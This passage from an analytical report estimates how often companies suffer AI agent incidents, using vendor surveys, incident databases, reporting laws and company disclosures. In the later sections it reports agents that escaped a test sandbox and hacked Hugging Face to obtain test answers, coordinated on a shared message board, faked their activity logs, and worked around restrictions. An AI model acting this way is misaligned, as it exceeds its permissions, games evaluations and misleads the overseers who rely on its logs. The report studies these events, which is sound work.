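The survey's 418 answers leave about as much uncertainty as an unbiased random sample of four organisations would. Adding respondents would barely help, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the bias. With 41,800 answers, the range would narrow by about a fifth of a percentage point.

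The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Assumed mean bias | Assumed standard deviation | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65% | 60% to 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 53% | 29% to 75% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 41% | 20% to 65% |
| 1 | 1 | 41% | 9% to 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 20% | 3% to 64% |
| −0.5 | 1 | 75% | 30% to 96% |

In the last row, the survey's figure is too low, which would happen if respondents missed or concealed enough incidents to outweigh everything that pushed the figure up. In a vendor's survey, this seems less likely than an upward bias, but it is quite possible in companies that can't tell an agent's actions from an employee's.

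A downward bias is more plausible for McKinsey's 8%, because people in charge of AI risk may be slow to admit failures. If that bias has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, the 8% becomes 19%, with a range of 3% to 63%. McKinsey and Token Security asked different questions, but after these corrections their ranges overlap from 9% to 63%, so the two figures may be compatible.

Four vendor-funded surveys of agent-related security incidents in the past year provide a rough check on the standard deviation of 1. They found 47%, 52%, 65% and 88%, and the standard deviation of these results in log-odds is 0.95. Four surveys are too few to confirm a standard deviation of 1, and they differed in whom they asked and when. Their spread also doesn't measure any error they all shared.

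The calculation so far uses only the survey. A reader who already had a view could combine it with the survey result. Suppose the reader thought beforehand that the true figure was around 30%, but would not have been surprised by anything from 6% to 75%. That view is about as uncertain as the corrected survey, so the two get roughly equal weight, and the combined estimate is 35%, with a range of 12% to 68%.

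Readers who don't want to commit to a single guess about the bias can set bounds on it instead, as Raices Cruz, Troffaes and colleagues (2022) do in *A robust Bayesian bias‐adjusted random effects model*. For the Token survey, a reader who assumed only that the mean bias lay between 0 and 2 would get a central estimate anywhere between 20% and 65%. That interval is wide because the reader knows so little about the bias.

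A manager can also work backwards from a decision, by calculating how large a bias would have to be to change it. *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis* applies this method to treatment recommendations. Suppose a company would buy monitoring software if at least 30% of organisations had had an incident. The true figure would be below 30% only if the Token survey had inflated the odds by a factor of more than 4.3. If the company's threshold were 50%, a factor of 1.9 would be enough. The manager may be able to judge whether a factor of 4.3 is believable even without knowing the actual bias.

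A rough estimate is often precise enough for a decision. Diamond and colleagues make a similar point about surveys of misleading advertisements, where a court wants to know whether roughly 20% of people were confused, rather than 40% or 5%, and an error of a few points hardly matters.

### Why averaging vendor surveys leaves their shared bias

Averaging many surveys reduces errors that differ from one survey to the next, because some are too high and others too low, but it doesn't reduce an error they all share. If every vendor prefers a broad definition of an incident, the average of 100 vendor surveys will reflect that definition as fully as a single survey does.

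Suppose each survey's bias has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, as before, and half of the variance is common to all vendor surveys. With n surveys, the variance of the average bias is 0.5 + 0.5/n, which never falls below 0.5. If each survey has 418 respondents and the average result is 65%, the corrected estimate is still 41%, and the uncertainty shrinks very slowly as more surveys are added.

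| Vendor surveys averaged | 95% range | Random answers with the same information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% to 83% | 4 |
| 4 | 13% to 76% | 7 |
| 10 | 14% to 75% | 8 |
| 100 | 15% to 73% | 8 |

By the usual formula for a random sample, ten such surveys with a combined 4,180 answers would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points. On these assumptions, the real uncertainty is about 20 times as large.

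Repeated alarming findings add less than they seem to. If ten surveys were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.29, together they would raise a 50% belief in high risk to 93%. But if all ten were alarming for the same reason, such as a loosely worded question they had all copied, they would count as one survey and raise the belief only to 56%.

Giving vendor surveys less weight doesn't solve the problem either, because halving the weight of every vendor survey leaves their average unchanged. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a scheme that gives randomised trials a weight of 1, registry studies 0.5 and case series 0.2. Such a scheme works only if the biases average out to zero or someone has already removed them.

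Election polls are the best place to measure shared bias, because they can be checked against the vote count. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 American state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, twice what most published margins of error implied. A 95% interval should contain the result 95% of the time, but intervals based on simple random sampling did so for only 73% of Senate polls and 88% of presidential polls.

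Shirani-Mehr and colleagues modelled each poll in log-odds, as the true result plus a bias shared by all polls of that election, with random variation around the total. The shared bias averaged about two points in either direction. Pollsters tend to miss the same hard-to-reach people and to make similar guesses about who will vote, so they make similar errors. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues point out that averaging more polls does not reduce this part of the error.

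Near 50%, two percentage points is only about 0.08 in log-odds, less than a tenth of the bias assumed for the Token survey, so that assumption could be far too pessimistic. If the Token survey had no average bias and a standard deviation of 0.2, its range would be 54% to 74%.

But surveys of AI incidents probably have larger errors than election polls. Respondents have to decide what counts as an incident and remember whether one happened, which is harder than saying whom they support. The Token and Zenity results also differ by 0.74 in log-odds. If the two surveys measured the same quantity, at least one was off by 0.37 or more, over four times the typical shared bias in election polls.

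Pollsters also have a strong incentive to correct themselves, because a firm that consistently favours one party will look foolish on election night. Across all the elections, the polls did not lean towards either party overall. AI vendors face no such test, and they all gain from errors in the same direction.

Surveys by the same producer can share a house effect, a steady tendency for that producer's figures to run higher or lower than others'. CSA fielded both April surveys, so any CSA house effect would be in both results and in their average. Comparing CSA's figures with other producers' figures on the same question could reveal it, but would not reveal a bias common to every producer that works for security vendors.

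Turner and colleagues faced the same difficulty in medicine. They treated the biases in their eight studies as unrelated, but acknowledged that the biases were probably positively correlated across studies and that they should therefore have discounted the results more.

Shared bias distorts trends less than levels. If CSA repeated the Token survey a year later with the same questionnaire and recruitment, and the figure rose from 65% to 75%, a constant bias would cancel out of the change in log-odds. With a bias of 1, the true figure would have risen from 41% to 52%, so the survey would overstate the level in both years but get the increase nearly right. This works only if the producer keeps everything the same.

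### What should shrink the discount

A sponsor can reduce the discount by disclosing more about how the survey was done. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), sets out what survey researchers should disclose. Diamond and colleagues draw on AAPOR's guidelines to list what a survey report should contain when someone offers it as evidence in court.

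| What the producer publishes | What readers can then judge | What they still can't |
|---|---|---|
| Full questionnaire | How loose the definition was | How respondents understood it |
| Base and response rate | Whom the percentage describes and how many people declined | Whether those who declined had fewer incidents |
| Anonymised data | Whether another reasonable analysis gives a different figure | Whether the answers were true |
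| A plan registered before fieldwork | Whether the sponsor dropped questions or changed the headline | Whether the question was fair |

The questionnaire probably matters most for incident surveys, because the definition of an incident has the largest effect on the figure. AAPOR requires researchers to publish the exact wording of any question whose results they report, along with any earlier material that might have influenced the answers. Diamond and colleagues describe a survey of prison administrators that began by asking for their help in defending the prison service in a lawsuit. The court excluded the survey, but a table of the results alone would not have shown the problem.

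Publishing the questionnaire narrows the range whatever the wording, but it can move the estimate toward the published figure or away from it. If the wording of the Token question turned out to be strict, the reader might cut the assumed effect of loose readings from 1.2–4 times the odds to 0.9–1.2 times, and the estimate would rise from 41% to 59%. If the wording turned out to be very loose, the reader might change the range to 3–5 times, and the estimate would fall to 28%. A sponsor who knows that its question was strict therefore has a good reason to publish the questionnaire, and readers may wonder whether the wording was loose if a sponsor doesn't.

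Respondent counts and response rates help readers judge who is missing from a survey. AAPOR expects researchers to supply, within 30 days of a request, the unweighted number of respondents behind each subgroup figure and the records needed to calculate a response rate or, for a sample that wasn't random, a participation rate. Diamond and colleagues give an example from a 2004 lawsuit over how much time workers spent preparing for their shifts. The surveyors approached people as they arrived but kept no record of refusals or of when each person took part. Nobody could rule out that people who came early, and so had more time to prepare, were also more willing to stop and answer.

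AAPOR also forbids researchers to give a margin of error for an opt-in sample unless they explain the statistical model behind it. CSA's release on the Token survey gives no margin of error, which is better than giving one that covers only sampling error. But the release omits how the researchers recruited respondents, whether they offered incentives and how they checked the quality of the answers, all of which AAPOR requires them to disclose.

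The US Supreme Court accepted less than this in 1995, when it upheld Florida's limits on lawyers who write to accident victims to offer their services. The majority relied on a summary of survey results prepared by the Florida Bar, which was defending the limits. Four justices dissented, and Justice Kennedy complained that the summary contained no copies of the surveys, no explanation of the methods and few indications of the sample size.

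Releasing the data lets other people try different definitions, bases and exclusions. AAPOR expects its members to share anonymised data on request, although they may hold it back for up to a year to finish their own analysis. Diamond and colleagues recommend that the released data include the respondents the researcher removed and the reasons for removing them, so that an opposing expert can test whether the removals changed the result. Those removals could matter a lot in a survey that rewards people for claiming to be security managers.

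Registering a plan before fieldwork is the best protection against selective release. In 1985, a manual for federal judges similarly proposed that parties show each other their questions before conducting a survey. Few have done so because, as Diamond and colleagues explain, a party that has revealed its plans must either present a damaging result or let everyone assume that the result was damaging. That risk is why registration should impress readers. If registration reduced the chance of an alarming headline in a low-risk world from 70% to 30%, the same headline would raise a 50% belief in high risk to 75% instead of 56%.

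None of these measures helps much with incidents that respondents never noticed or chose to hide. Even if disclosure removed all doubt about the other three sources of bias in the Token survey, the range would still be about 19% to 67%, which is as wide as the range from a random sample of around 13 answers.

AAPOR also requires researchers to correct a sponsor's factual distortions of their results in a public forum as similar as possible to the original one. The code exempts differences of opinion about interpretation, and a sponsor who had called occasional violations "routine" might well claim that exemption.

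A result that goes against the sponsor's interest deserves a smaller discount than anything else the sponsor publishes. In the earlier example, a vendor's survey had a 90% chance of looking alarming if the risk was high and a 70% chance if it was low, so its chance of looking reassuring was 10% if the risk was high and 30% if it was low. A reassuring result would lower a reader's belief in high risk from 50% to 25%, a change four times as large as an alarming result would cause. This assumes that the vendor would publish a reassuring result. Many would not, so such results will be rare.

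Readers also need to check that the result really is unwelcome to the sponsor. In Token's survey, 66% of respondents had clear guardrails, and the incident rate was 65%. Together, these figures suggest that existing guardrails are not enough, which could help a company that sells controls, even though the 66% might look awkward for it on its own.

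## Checking surveys against other sources

Discounting a survey figure for bias depends on a guess about the size of the bias, so a reader who needs a more reliable estimate has to look beyond surveys. Triangulation means estimating one quantity from several sources, and it works only when the sources' errors have different causes. Suppose two sources each have a 30% chance of badly exaggerating how many companies had an AI incident. If their errors are unrelated, there is only a 9% chance that both exaggerate, so agreement between them is fairly reassuring. But if both rely on the same press release, that chance stays at 30%, and the second source adds nothing.

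Comparing sources that err in opposite directions can also help, because the true number of incidents probably lies between their counts. A loosely worded survey tends to overcount incidents, while most alternatives to surveys miss some.

| Source | What it counts | Likely error as a guide to how common incidents are |
|---|---|---|
| Press-based database | Events that journalists covered | Far too low |
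| Legally required reports | Events above a legal threshold, at companies the law covers | Far too low |
| Government survey | What a sample from a known list of firms reports | Either way |
| Technical logs | Actions that software recorded | Too high if every alert counts, too low if agents act under employees' names |
| Insurance claims | Losses that a policy covers and the customer claims | Too low |
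| Company disclosures | Events that a company found and chose to publish | Too low |
| Outside evaluators | Events in the records that a company lets them see | Too low |

### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database, an open collection started in 2020, covers cases where AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Human editors review each submission, which makes the records more reliable but slows additions, and the coverage favours English-language media and prominent events. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically collects news reports in many languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

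These numbers are compatible with McKinsey's finding that 8% of organisations had an AI incident, even though they look tiny beside it. The United States and Britain have about 85,000 businesses with at least 250 employees. If 8% of them, or 6,800, had three incidents each, the total would be about 20,000. The database's 362 incidents would be less than 2% of that total, even if all of them had happened at these companies. Most incidents could go unrecorded because journalists rarely hear about minor ones, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder, and few would write about them if they did.

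Many recorded incidents also differ from the kind these surveys ask about. Stanford HAI's examples from 2025 include fraudsters who used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to deceive his fans, and scammers who copied the website of the bankrupt retailer Joann Fabrics. An IT manager answering a survey about their company's AI agents would have no reason to mention either.

Neither count shows what share of companies have had trouble with AI. The databases count events, so one company could account for ten entries, and they don't record how many companies used AI without any trouble.

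The trend in incidents is also hard to interpret without a measure of how much AI is used. The AI Incident Database's count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025, while the share of organisations reporting an incident in the McKinsey survey stayed at 8%. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, puts the growth in companies' spending on advanced AI at over 300% in 2025. If use grew as fast as spending, incidents per unit of use fell by about 60%. But spending is a crude measure of use, and changes in journalists' interest in AI can affect the count, so these figures don't show whether AI became safer or more dangerous.

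### Vendor surveys in the OECD monitor

The OECD monitor may seem to confirm a vendor's survey because the monitor itself includes vendor surveys. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps* is an entry about a 2026 survey by Bitdefender, which sells security software. The monitor labels the entry an "AI incident". The AI-generated explanation for the label is that 59.2% of respondents had experienced AI-driven social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or money), so harm had already occurred. Harm may well have occurred, but the entry describes a survey rather than an event, and it identifies no particular attack or victim.

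SailPoint's survey, in which 80% of companies reported unintended actions by AI agents, appears in at least two entries in the OECD's AI incident monitor. One of them, *Heightened Security Risks in AI Agent Adoption*, combines the survey with other industry reports and is labelled an "AI incident". The monitor also labels the entry's eight news articles individually, four as incidents, two as hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet) and two as background. Three of the eight are copies of SailPoint's press release, published on different news sites under almost the same headline. The monitor labels two of these copies incidents and the third a hazard.

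The other entry, OECD's *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns*, classifies the survey as a hazard because it describes no incident, but the entry's summary mentions breaches of sensitive data. A fourth entry, the OECD's on an API security report, is also classified as a hazard. The monitor carries a warning not to present its contents as the OECD's official views.

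Such entries can hardly affect the monitor's totals. Stanford HAI's chart links to a search for incidents only, so hazards should not count towards the 435. Even if vendors published ten surveys a month and the monitor labelled all of them incidents, they would make up about 3% of the recent monthly average of 326.

The problem is greater in a narrow search. If someone looked for security incidents involving companies' own agents, and five of the 20 entries they found came from vendor surveys, a quarter of the apparently independent evidence would come from vendors. They could solve this by opening each entry and keeping only those that describe a specific event.

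### Estimating what is missing from every list

Capture–recapture is a way to estimate how many cases are missing from two lists. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks.

Suppose one database lists 300 AI incidents and another lists 200, and 60 incidents are in both. The first database therefore contains 30% of the incidents in the second (60 out of 200). If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 300/0.3, or 1,000. In general, if the lists have n₁ and n₂ cases and share m of them, the estimated total is:

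N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The two lists together contain 440 different incidents, so the estimate implies that another 560 are on neither list. The 95% range for the estimated total, counting only chance error, is about 810 to 1,190.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Databases built from news reports violate this assumption, because a widely covered incident is likely to end up in both. Suppose there really were 1,000 incidents, and 200 of them got wide press coverage.

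| | Widely covered | Little covered | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| On the first list | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| On the second list | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| On both | 144 | 6 | 150 |
| Estimated total | 200 | 800 | 400 |

The lists are the same size as before, but they now share 150 incidents instead of 60, so the formula gives 400 when the true number is 1,000. An analyst who knew which incidents had been widely covered could apply the formula to each group separately and get the right answer. But the estimate of 800 would rest on six shared cases, and two more would reduce it to 600.

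No version of the method can count incidents that had no chance of reaching either list. If companies had kept another 5,000 incidents secret, only the true figures in the table would change.

The estimate can also be too high. If the databases described the same events so differently that an analyst recognised only 30 of 60 shared cases, the formula would give 2,000 instead of 1,000. This could easily happen, since the OECD monitor has separate entries for one SailPoint survey.

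An estimate based on the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor would mostly describe incidents that interest journalists. Two lists from different channels, such as insurance claims and reports to a regulator, would be better. Survey responses can't serve as one of the lists because they are usually anonymous and nobody can match them to named cases.

### What the reporting laws have yielded

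Laws that require companies to report incidents could provide a list that doesn't depend on journalists. But as of early December 2026, neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act seems to have produced a published count of incidents.

SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), normally within 15 days. Developers and members of the public can report confidentially through a portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The law, as published on Counsel Stack, exempts these reports from California's public records act. The first annual report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

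That report may be short, because the threshold for reporting an incident is high. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition. Companies that must report an incident need to provide little more than a date and a short summary.

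An attack in July 2026 fell below the threshold. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, revealed that its own agents were responsible. During an internal test of their hacking skills, they had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, a Cal OES official told legislators in August that it "did not meet the threshold". The site also reports that the law didn't cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. California's attorney general has nevertheless sued OpenAI over the attack.

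SB 53's high reporting threshold makes it a poor source for estimating how common incidents are, although a short list is easier to act on. Cal OES told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. A November press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), proposes wider reporting and cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Even if all of those incidents occurred, the January report could still list no critical safety incidents. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risk, but concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

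In Europe, companies and lawyers are still working out which incidents to report. The AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that it isn't entirely clear how serious an incident has to be. A European Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on an incident known as RubyGems. Hennis (2026) describes a report that OpenAI did file, possibly without having to, in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

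The AI Office may learn more by asking developers for information than by waiting for their reports. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked other firms. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases.

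These reports come from a handful of developers, so even perfect compliance would reveal little about the thousands of companies that use AI agents. The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, could also eventually produce reports from a wider range of companies. But White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says that most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027. The delay may not formally apply to incident reporting, which is in a different chapter of the Act, but few reports seem likely before then.

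### Company disclosures and outside investigators

AI developers have disclosed far more than these laws have made public. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covers one batch of OpenAI's disclosures. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that by mid-October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), also from October, describes unintended actions its Claude models took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

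Disclosures like these are strong evidence that such events happen, because a company has little reason to invent embarrassing ones. A single well-documented case refutes a claim that agents never attack outside systems. But calculating how often these events happen also requires the number of agent runs. With 19 cases, the rate would be a million times higher for 10,000 runs than for 10 billion.

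The number of disclosures also depends on how hard a company looks. OpenAI's agents may have misbehaved more in May and June than in other months, or staff may have searched those months more thoroughly. Anthropic's earlier search of 481 million transcripts is more informative because the total number of transcripts searched is known, but a share of transcripts does not show what share of companies had an incident.

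Company disclosures leave out incidents that the company hasn't noticed. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it didn't know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed the attack either, the best-known AI incident of 2026 might be missing from every source in this section.

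Outside investigators can find more, but only where the company lets them look. OpenAI allowed two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the attack. Mission Local reports that their access covered just 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, even though the company had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Within those limits, they learned details that no survey would capture. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, around 700 had joined the attack, and agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

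### Logs, insurance claims and government surveys

Those faked logs show that technical logs, which might otherwise be the best source, can be unreliable. Logs don't depend on anyone's memory or on how respondents understand the word "incident", but someone still has to decide which recorded actions count as incidents. A monitoring tool might flag 1,000 actions a month, of which two did any harm, and a vendor could truthfully publish either number. Vendors also see only their own customers' logs.

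Insurance claims have two advantages over surveys. An insurer usually checks a claim before paying it, which should remove most false reports, and it knows how many policies it has sold, so it can calculate the rate of claims. But claims leave out losses that don't exceed the deductible, that the policy doesn't cover, or that the customer never noticed.

For now, insurers can't provide a useful figure for the risk from AI agents. Trout and colleagues explain that most of this risk falls under existing cyber, professional liability and general liability policies that don't mention AI. An insurer could therefore pay for an agent's mistake and record it as an ordinary data breach. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses, which could make claims fall even while incidents rise. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared incident database. Trout works for a company that underwrites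 AI risk, and several of the co-authors work for insurers, so they gain if businesses want AI insurance. But admitting that insurers lack good data does little to sell that insurance, so their financial interest gives little reason to doubt the admission.

Government surveys are most useful for establishing the denominator of a percentage. The Census Bureau already asks a known sample of American firms about AI use, so it could add a question about agent incidents at little expense. Readers would then at least know which firms the percentage described.

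### "Most firms using agents had an incident last year"

A vendor might make this claim, and a reader can test it with the sources above.

Checking a survey against other sources starts with a fixed definition and base. Here, an incident is a confirmed event in the past 12 months in which an AI agent's action exposed data, lost money or disrupted a service. The base is firms with more than 100 employees that use AI agents, each counted once. "Most" means more than half.

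The next step is to list the sources and mark which ones are likely to share errors.

| Source | Figure | Fit with the definition | Likely to share errors with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | 47% | Loose | Other vendor surveys, especially Token Security's |
| Gravitee | 52% | Loose, includes privacy incidents | Other vendor surveys |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | 65% | Loose | Other vendor surveys, especially Zenity's |
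| AvePoint | 88% | Loose | Other vendor surveys |
| VentureBeat | 18% | Fairly close | Other surveys, if respondents missed incidents |
| EMA for Cequence | 29% | Fairly close | Other surveys, including vendors' |
| Stanford HAI and McKinsey | 8% | Any AI incident, with or without agents | Other surveys, if respondents missed incidents |
| AI Incident Database | 362 in a year | No base | OECD monitor |
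| OECD monitor | 435 in a month | No base | AI Incident Database and vendor surveys |

The databases and company disclosures confirm that such incidents happen, so the true figure is above zero, but they can't provide a percentage. The range has to come from the surveys, which fall into two groups.

The four loosely worded vendor surveys average about 65%, which the earlier discount for bias reduces to 41%. The two surveys with stricter questions, from VentureBeat and EMA, average 23%. Their respondents probably missed some incidents and misreported others, so the calculation assumes that these errors cancel out on average but are as uncertain as the vendor surveys' bias. Weighting the two groups equally, so that the four similar vendor surveys don't dominate the result, gives an estimate of 31%. If the groups' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% range is 10% to 65%, and the true figure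 has about a one in seven chance of exceeding half.

Other reasonable assumptions would change these numbers:

| Assumption | Estimate | 95% range | Chance that "most" is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 31% | 10% to 65% | 14% |
| 18% of the firms surveyed had no agents | 38% | 12% to 80% | 28% |
| Vendor surveys have no average bias | 43% | 15% to 76% | 35% |
| McKinsey's 8% joins the stricter group | 27% | 9% to 60% | 8% |

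The claim is therefore probably false under this definition, though nobody could rule it out. It could easily be true under a looser one. VentureBeat's figure was 54% and EMA's was 65% when near misses were included, so a vendor's claim that most firms had "an incident or a near miss" would be much better supported.

Whether a range of 10% to 65% is precise enough depends on the decision. Suppose monitoring software would halve a firm's chance of an incident, and an incident would cost $500,000 on average. If the software costs $20,000 a year, it pays for itself when the chance of an incident is above 8%. The whole range is above that, so a typical firm should buy the software, and a more precise survey wouldn't change the decision. If the software costs $100,000 a year, the threshold is 40%, which is well inside the range. In that case, the firm would learn more from checking its own agents'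 logs for a month than from another survey of other companies.

An insurer couldn't set a premium from this range, because the expected number of affected customers is more than six times as high at the top as at the bottom. A regulator also couldn't use it to tell whether incidents had become more common since last year, unless the change was very large.
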